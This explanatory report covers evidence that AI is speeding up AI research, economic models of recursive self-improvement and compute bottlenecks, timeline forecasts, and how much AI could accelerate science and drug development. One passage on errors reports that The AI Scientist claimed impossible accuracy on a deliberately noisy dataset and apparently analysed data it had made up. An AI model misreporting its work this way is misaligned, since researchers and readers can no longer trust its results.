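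Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw test results for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

METR concluded that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at roughly this pace. METR's range for the speedup, 1.3 to 3 times, reflects its overall judgment of the evidence, not a statistical calculation.

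The main public evidence is a benchmark index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts many benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the old one fails all the hardest tests and the new one passes all the easy ones. METR found that Anthropic's best scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

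The result depends on how METR does the analysis, and other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case leaving out those companies' models is more reasonable. METR does not settle which explanation is right.

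The scores of newer, unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes it hard to explain the change as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit that explanation. The size of the change surprised some close observers, including Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

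METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but it thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

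Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

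The missing material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods are improving, forecasts, and details of what might slow progress. Readers can see the benchmark trend, but Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the 80% figure, and METR acknowledges that the public has to do so more than would be ideal. Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them.

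Bot Mutiny also describes two problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety research and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also says it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

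### What could make the estimate wrong

Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Training works best on these tasks, so scores on them could rise twice as fast while harder-to-judge abilities improve more slowly. METR calls the link between the index and broader real-world ability uncertain. Anthropic's models also already solve most of the tasks in its benchmarks, so the few remaining hard tasks have a large influence on the measured trend.

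METR compared recent progress with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, which seems to have been already fast by historical standards. On Epoch AI's index, the best scores from all developers began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The apparent acceleration since then is therefore probably not just a return to normal after a slow period.

Coding agents can't have caused that earlier jump, because they did not become common until 2025. The jump roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. A new training method could have had a similar effect in late 2025, and people might have found it without much help from AI.

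The estimate could also be too low if, for example, AI is closer to automating the research than METR thinks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

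## Could AI that improves AI lead to runaway progress?

AI that improves AI could lead to runaway progress. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI sooner, but ideas get harder to find, and testing them takes compute. Researchers have not measured these effects well enough to say how likely runaway progress is. Many forecasters greatly shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. Some now expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027.

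### Good's argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Those machines could design better ones in turn, leaving people far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly, including cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that definition, Anthropic's use of Claude to write most of its code already counts, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows.

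In his argument, Good didn't specify how long each step takes. If every machine could design a better one but needed twice as long as its predecessor, progress would slow down. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) therefore define an explosion by its speed, as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a new model to work on its successor almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

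### A model of the feedback loop

Most recent models of the process adapt a formula for technological progress that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^a

Here A is software quality, measured by how much research an AI system can do with a fixed amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. L is research effort. The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If a is lower, the rate less than doubles, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

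Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^a / A^b. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls as the software improves, so a company has to keep hiring to keep up the same pace.

Now suppose AI does all the research on fixed hardware. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then scales as A^(a−b). Progress speeds up if a is larger than b, slows down if it is smaller, and stays at a constant exponential rate if they are equal.

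If a − b is 0.2, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If a − b is −0.2, the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long. Starting from a doubling that takes a year, the two cases soon diverge:

| Doubling of software quality | a − b = 0.2 | a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
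| Fifth | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better in both cases. In the faster case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. Something would stop the process first, but the formula could still describe a very large improvement before then.

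### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

Progress accelerates if a is larger than b, which means a/b is larger than 1. Researchers estimate this ratio from historical data. If software quality and research effort have both grown at steady rates, a/b equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if quality doubled three times while effort doubled twice, the ratio is 1.5.

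Chan and colleagues cite work by Ho and Whitfill that found central estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If the ratio stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

These estimates rely on limited data and a simplified model, and Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial. Research effort is hard to measure because it combines people's work with compute for experiments, and both have grown. Counting only the people credits them with progress that compute made possible, which makes the ratio too high.

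The ratio could also fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI companies have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that automated research could still increase output by far more than the growing difficulty reduces it. That is plausible just after automation, when the workforce would suddenly expand. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ. But this expansion would happen only once, and continued acceleration would still require a/b to stay above 1.

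It is also unclear how much millions of AI researchers would add. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a factory with twice the workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods. But two research teams can end up producing the same blueprint, and the second copy is nearly worthless. This duplication lowers the value of *a* in the formula. Copies of one model may be especially likely to produce the same ideas.

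Full automation may also come gradually. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models a period in which some research tasks still need people. During this period, better software gets more AI work out of the same chips and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the long run, the weaker of these two effects determines the pace of progress. For example, a company with a million AI researchers might still spend most of its time waiting for a few people to choose between their proposals.

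### How quickly can the loop repeat?

The formula treats progress as continuous, but AI companies improve their models in steps. Ord calls the time between steps the generation time and shows that it limits how explosive the process can be.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose AI systems that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. All the doublings, however many there are, fit into four years. This works only if the cycles can keep shrinking toward zero. If a cycle can never take less than a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it could not reach infinity in a finite time.

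Leading companies' training runs can take three months or more. A company can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how short the cycle can get. Ord expects accelerating growth to end when the cycle stops getting shorter. The change before then could still be very large, because a few cycles that each multiplied research output by ten would be enough to meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion.

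### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

AI researchers learn what works mostly by running experiments, and the compute for experiments does not grow if the hardware is fixed. How much this limits progress depends on whether extra research work can make up for a lack of compute (the two are substitutes) or is of little use without more compute (they are complements).

The elasticity of substitution (σ), used earlier for code and other work, also measures this. If σ is below 1, progress has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers a company runs. If work and compute matter equally at the start, that maximum is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting speed.

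| Elasticity (σ) | Maximum speed of progress with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

In 2025 Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and machinery in American manufacturing, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If AI research is similar, it could go at most about five or six times as fast as it does today, and a runaway process would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient.

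Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. The figures come from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, whereas automation could multiply research work by thousands. They measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster. AI researchers also have options that a washing machine factory doesn't, such as running smaller experiments and stopping unpromising ones early.

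Experiments also need less compute as software improves. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Skeptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and those runs keep growing. Davidson replies that such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, yet software progress hasn't slowed. Companies hired many more researchers over that time, which might have made up for the scarcity, but more researchers should not have helped if experiments of this size were a strict bottleneck.

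In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity from AI companies' spending. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. When one of two substitutes gets cheaper, buyers spend a larger share of their money on it; with complements, they spend a smaller share. The companies' spending shifted toward compute, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, extra research work could easily make up for a lack of compute.

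Whitfill and Wu then assumed that companies need experiments near the size of their largest training runs. The elasticity was −0.10, or effectively zero, so AI researchers would achieve almost nothing extra without more of those experiments. The same spending data support opposite conclusions, depending on which kind of experiment matters. Whitfill and Wu also assumed in both calculations that companies divide their money efficiently and that all researchers are equally good.

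*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses Jones's formula but replaces research effort with compute for experiments, so the growth of models' time horizons depends on how fast compute grows. If this is right, automating research would not lead to runaway progress by itself, because automated researchers do not create more chips.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues the other side with a thought experiment. It compares companies that each have 10 million chip-years of compute but different amounts of time to use it. A normal company has 10 million chips for a year. A slow one has 500 million chips for about a week, so its staff have hardly any time to think between experiments. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less. By the same logic, an automated company with 200,000 chips, 50 years and a larger staff of world-class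 researchers should achieve far more than the normal one. *Slow corporations* estimates, as a best guess, that its progress would be about 20 times as fast. The comparison makes a strict bottleneck seem less likely.

AI researchers disagree too. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews. Some interviewees saw it as an engineering challenge and others as a physical barrier. Many also thought AI would find it harder to come up with good research ideas than to carry them out. Two said the difficulty lies in telling good ideas from bad ones, which is harder for AI than producing a long list.

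AI systems that do research also need compute to run. In July 2026, METR (2026) compared what it cost people and agents to make a small language model train faster. At the margin, each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labor. Agents were better value than people only below a certain budget, which was somewhere between $0 and $3,000. The results were preliminary and predate newer models, but they show that a large supply of AI labor may not be cheap.

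Davidson thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would not slow the process much until AI was doing around 100,000 times as much research work as people do. Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. By Davidson's definition, an explosion is a gain in under a year, without more hardware, equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute.

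### Cotra's argument

These models describe what might happen after AI has taken over the research. In November 2026, the day after METR published its estimate, Cotra argued that a very fast process may already have begun. Cotra starts from the estimate, described in the previous section, that Anthropic's researchers may need to be about ten times as productive to keep progress at twice its old pace. The company is hiring at much the same rate as before, so as the easy ideas run out, AI has to help more and more to maintain that pace.

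A tenfold speed-up is more than a company would get from ten times as many employees, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

The next and most speculative step is that better models will speed up researchers further, bringing the next models sooner. If this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every time AI advances by what used to be two years' worth. After the first doubling, the next such advance takes 12 months, then six, then three, and the whole series ends within two years. But if the doubling was a one-time jump, each such advance will keep taking 12 months. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*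 that even a one-time jump could bring superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029.

Greenblatt's formula weights researchers' work at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, so researchers need to be only about 3.5 times as productive to double progress. Cotra weights the two equally, which would make that factor four, so the weights explain little of the difference between Greenblatt's figure and Cotra's. Most of the difference comes from Cotra's point that doubling overall progress requires up to three times the progress in methods. With Greenblatt's weights, tripling progress requires researchers to be about 7.4 times as productive. The allowance for used-up ideas accounts for the rest of the difference.

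Both calculations assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between research work and compute, so neither limits how fast progress can go. With an elasticity of 0.67, tripling the rate of discovery would take about 42 times as much research work, far more than the increase even Anthropic's own staff report. If methods are improving three times as fast, research work and compute are probably better substitutes than an elasticity of 0.67 implies.

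In practice, compute is growing too. Kwa notes that it is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's weights multiplies the total input to research by about 1.6 each year, even if AI gives no further help. Part of that increase only makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, but it means AI does not have to sustain the acceleration alone.

### Reasons for doubt

Cotra's result depends heavily on its starting point. METR found a speedup of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. By Cotra's reasoning, methods would then be improving 1.8 times as fast, which requires only about 3.2 times as much research work. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks, and progress on these may not carry over to choosing research directions.

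An apparent acceleration can have other causes. In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model's high scores might be a fluke or come from an unusually large training run. Todd thought researchers were really about 1.6 times as productive, enough to make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The newer models METR examined have since stayed on the steeper trend, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. By November, Todd was extrapolating from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

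Another objection is that the remaining tasks are the hardest. Agents can already write most of the code, but in Epoch AI's October test they failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. If research judgment improves slowly, people will remain the bottleneck however fast the coding gets. A commenter on Todd's post similarly argued that a junior programmer who can finish projects lasting several weeks cannot yet plan one lasting several years.

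In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) thinks AI companies need less of this judgment than other scientists do. Mathematicians value new concepts and theories, whereas a company mainly wants a training recipe that scores better, even if no one understands why. AI is already very good at well-defined problems that reward persistence and connecting ideas from different fields. Patel cites an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas. This makes AI research look easier to automate than most science. But checking a training method takes compute and time, and noise can mislead the agents, as it did in Epoch AI's test.

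Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding deserves some weight because METR saw internal data that other forecasters have not. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence is.

### Forecasts compared with what happened

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

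The group has changed its forecasts several times since. One of its milestones is an automated coder, which is good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, which is good enough that the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
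|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters: likely in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also made a large change based on judgment, lowering the horizon an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder.

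METR's report led to the biggest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI is now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts the speedup five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. Measured progress had been behind the scenario, so AI seems to be speeding up research more than the forecasters expected at its current level of ability.

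They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. For a superhuman AI researcher, simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, while their main model, adjusted to match METR's result, gives a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on the same recent data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. The main model also missed the acceleration, and the group has not settled on why, so changing its starting point is not enough to correct it.

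Forecasts of a slowdown have not been accurate so far either. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that time horizons would soon grow more slowly, returning to a doubling every seven months by 2027, as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning cheaply. By November, horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months. The same post guessed that AI might double the pace of companies' research once models had time horizons of about six months, which it expected in early 2028 if the fast trend continued. METR's estimate of such a doubling came more than a year earlier, when the best measured horizon was about a working week.

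Other observers have also shortened their forecasts, though not all by as much. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but earlier in 2026 would have put it most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a great deal.

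In a November 27 debate hosted by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Ege Erdil gave a roughly 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

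## How much faster could science as a whole go?

AI could make some fields many times faster, but medicine and other experimental sciences will probably speed up much less until machines can do nearly every part of the work. Volunteers can now check an enormous proof in a day, but testing whether a drug protects the lungs for a year still takes a year. Optimists expect AI to find ways around most such delays, while many economists expect the slowest steps to limit progress for decades.

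### If AI could do all of the research

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky (2021) imagined AI systems that could do everything people do to advance science and technology. He called this PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement.

The argument's main premise is that innovation depends on the number of minds working on it. Computers already help, but people still have to do part of the work, and the human population grows slowly. If AI systems could do all of it, anyone with enough computers could copy them and run the copies at high speed. The copies could also find ways to make more and better AI systems to do research, as in Good's argument. Karnofsky thinks this could cause explosive progress even if the systems were only as good as people at research.

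Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* argues that steady growth is a less natural assumption than it seems. Economic growth has sped up greatly over human history and is now near its highest rate ever. It cannot continue at this rate for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms. That is a reason to take explosive growth seriously, though Karnofsky considers stagnation and collapse possible too.

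The argument holds only if AI does all, or very nearly all, of the work. If people still had to do a tenth of it, the number of people would limit the pace.

### A century of biology in a decade

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. Both that essay and his later *The Adolescence of Technology* define powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He expects it to work as a virtual biologist that can design experiments, direct robots or people to run them and invent new methods, as well as analyze data.

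Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of biology's progress. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for these reasons:

- The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.
- Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.
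- Successful projects often started small, so money was not the main thing missing.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a scientist who makes one breakthrough gets more money, better equipment and better students. A second breakthrough therefore doesn't show that a lack of skill held other laboratories back. Ideas that people should have tried sooner are also easy to spot in hindsight, because people forget the equally promising ones that failed. But the 2026 proof about the zeta function, which combined existing results, supports Amodei's view that useful connections remain unnoticed.

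Amodei expects the time experiments take to limit how fast AI can advance science. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and some experiments can't start until others finish. He therefore doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, though he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years if enough work can happen in parallel.

### One drug, from target to trial

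Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a good test of how much time AI can save because it is further along in development than most drugs that AI helped to design. The disease scars the lungs, and without treatment half of patients die within two to three years.

Insilico Medicine's software ranked possible drug targets using data from patients' tissue and the scientific literature, and ranked a protein called TNIK first. A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose structure other researchers had already measured. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first promising molecules bound tightly to the protein but dissolved poorly and broke down too fast in liver tests. Chemists and software then improved them until one was good enough to develop.

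All this took about 18 months, while *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as typical. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* cautions that the 18-month figure comes from the industry itself. The usual trial lengths below come from AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Stage | Rentosertib | Usual length | What AI can shorten |
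|---|---|---|---|
| Find a target and design a molecule | 2019 to February 2021 | 3–5 years | Most of it |
| Phase I: is it safe? | 78 healthy volunteers in the main trial | Several months | Planning and analysis |
| Phase II: does it seem to work? | 71 patients, treated for 12 weeks | Several months to 2 years | Recruitment and the choice of patients and doses |
| Phase III: does it work in a large group? | 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks | 1–4 years | Recruitment and analysis, but not the 52 weeks |
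| Review by regulators | Not yet reached | Varies | Paperwork |

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient in the phase III trial had received a dose, more than five years after the company chose the molecule. If recruitment takes a year, the last patients will finish treatment in late 2028, so approval is very unlikely before 2029, about ten years after the project began. At the usual pace of discovery, the whole process would have taken 11.5 to 13.5 years. On these assumptions, AI has cut the total by an eighth to a quarter, and discovering the drug instantly would have saved only another 18 months.

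Rentosertib may also fail. In the phase II trial, patients on the best dose could breathe out 98 milliliters more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. It is not yet known whether this benefit will last a year in a larger group (McTiernan, 2026, *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*).

AI could help more by choosing drugs that work than by designing them quickly. According to the FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase I, 33% of those pass phase II, and 25–30% of those pass phase III, so about 6% get through all three. If better targets doubled the success rate in phase II, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many medicines, even if no trial ran any faster.

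So far there is little evidence that AI can speed up science as a whole. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have passed phase I trials more often than other drugs, but that the advantage may not last. Phase I mostly tests safety, so a well-designed molecule can pass even if its target has nothing to do with the disease. One AI-identified drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get beyond an early trial. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed.

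Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Researchers need many patients to detect a small benefit, but only about a quarter as many if the benefit is twice as large. Regulators also approve very effective drugs sooner. Covid-19 vaccines were approved in nine months, but people were catching Covid-19 so quickly that researchers soon had enough cases to tell whether the vaccines worked. A drug meant to slow aging would take much longer to test, unless AI also finds an early sign that reliably predicts the long-term result.

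### Why the slowest tasks matter most

Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet came into use.

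Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now make up a share s of the economy's costs, total output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks. Software is about 2% of the US economy. Work that someone could do remotely on a computer is perhaps a third.

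| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

The speed limits for AI research in the previous section come from the same formula, with half of the work automated. At the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, unlimited output of 95% of tasks would make the economy only about 3.6 times as large, and later growth would depend on how quickly people got better at the other 5%.

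In one simulated economy, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at their usual pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. Karnofsky, like the economists, says that people remain the bottleneck until AI can do everything, and Jones and Tonetti, like the optimists, find that growth explodes once it can. The two sides differ mainly on how soon AI will automate the last tasks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, thinks automation will come sooner than Jones assumes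 and therefore expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

History can't settle how much faster science could go, because no earlier technology could take over research as a whole. But it does give us good reason to ask which tasks will be left. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the last bottleneck will be checking, so even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that people had to verify would limit growth. The growing backlog of unread AI-written research is an early example of this bottleneck.

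Science could advance quickly even if the economy grew slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that better health could matter more to people than AI's effect on total output. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be a major achievement even if it barely changed the growth rate.

### More papers on fewer topics

Stanford HAI counts about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than in 2024 and 6.8% of the total.

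*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers from several decades. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered about a 5% narrower range of topics, and the scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people toward questions that already have plenty of data.

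The threefold difference may partly reflect which researchers choose to use AI. Most of the papers also predate language models, so the study provides little evidence about agents. The narrowing is plausible because prediction models need data, but the conflicting studies of AlphaFold show that it is hard to measure.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025) used software to detect AI-written text in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. After scientists appeared to start using a language model, they posted between a third and three-fifths more papers, depending on the archive. The gains were larger for those who were probably not native English speakers, which suggests that much of the benefit came from faster writing.

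Polished writing also became a worse guide to quality. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex prose were more likely to be later published in a journal or at a conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be.

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a much-cited paper that an MIT doctoral student released in 2024, claimed that an AI tool had helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or results and asked for its withdrawal, so the paper is not usable evidence of AI's effect on discovery itself.

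### Could more papers slow science down?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* (2025) that producing more papers may not help and could do harm. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by many measures progress did not speed up. They think progress is limited by how quickly scientists can absorb and build on new ideas, and they compare using AI to write more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a tollbooth. Too many papers can make the problem worse, because busy readers fall back on work that is already famous.

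They also worry that accurate predictions can take the place of understanding. Ancient astronomers kept adding circles to their Earth-centered model until it predicted the planets' positions fairly well, although the basic picture was wrong. A scientist with a powerful prediction model may likewise have less reason to look for a better theory.

Errors add to the problem. Undark reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues gave research systems a deliberately noisy dataset. The AI Scientist sometimes reported 95% or 100% accuracy, which the noise made impossible. It seems to have run some of its analysis on data it had made up.

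One reply is that if ideas get harder to find, progress might have slowed without the 500-fold growth in papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that most scientific progress comes from small advances. AI could also ease the bottleneck. Zitnik proposes systems that continuously compare hypotheses with new experimental results and record which results bear on which hypotheses, so scientists would not have to piece this together from thousands of papers.

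These replies show that AI does not have to slow science down, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the number of papers is a poor measure of progress. Universities and funders that keep rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish will encourage them to use AI to write more, whether or not anyone learns from those papers.

### The Genesis Mission

Governments are also trying to speed up science with AI. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which the US Department of Energy runs. The mission is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories so that AI systems can use them together. The department's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

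Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year, far less than the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects in biology. By February 2026 the department had signed agreements with 24 organizations and chosen 26 problems to work on, but these were only preparations. Judging the mission's success will require a measure of scientific productivity that doesn't just count papers.

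## Could automated science help people make biological or chemical weapons?

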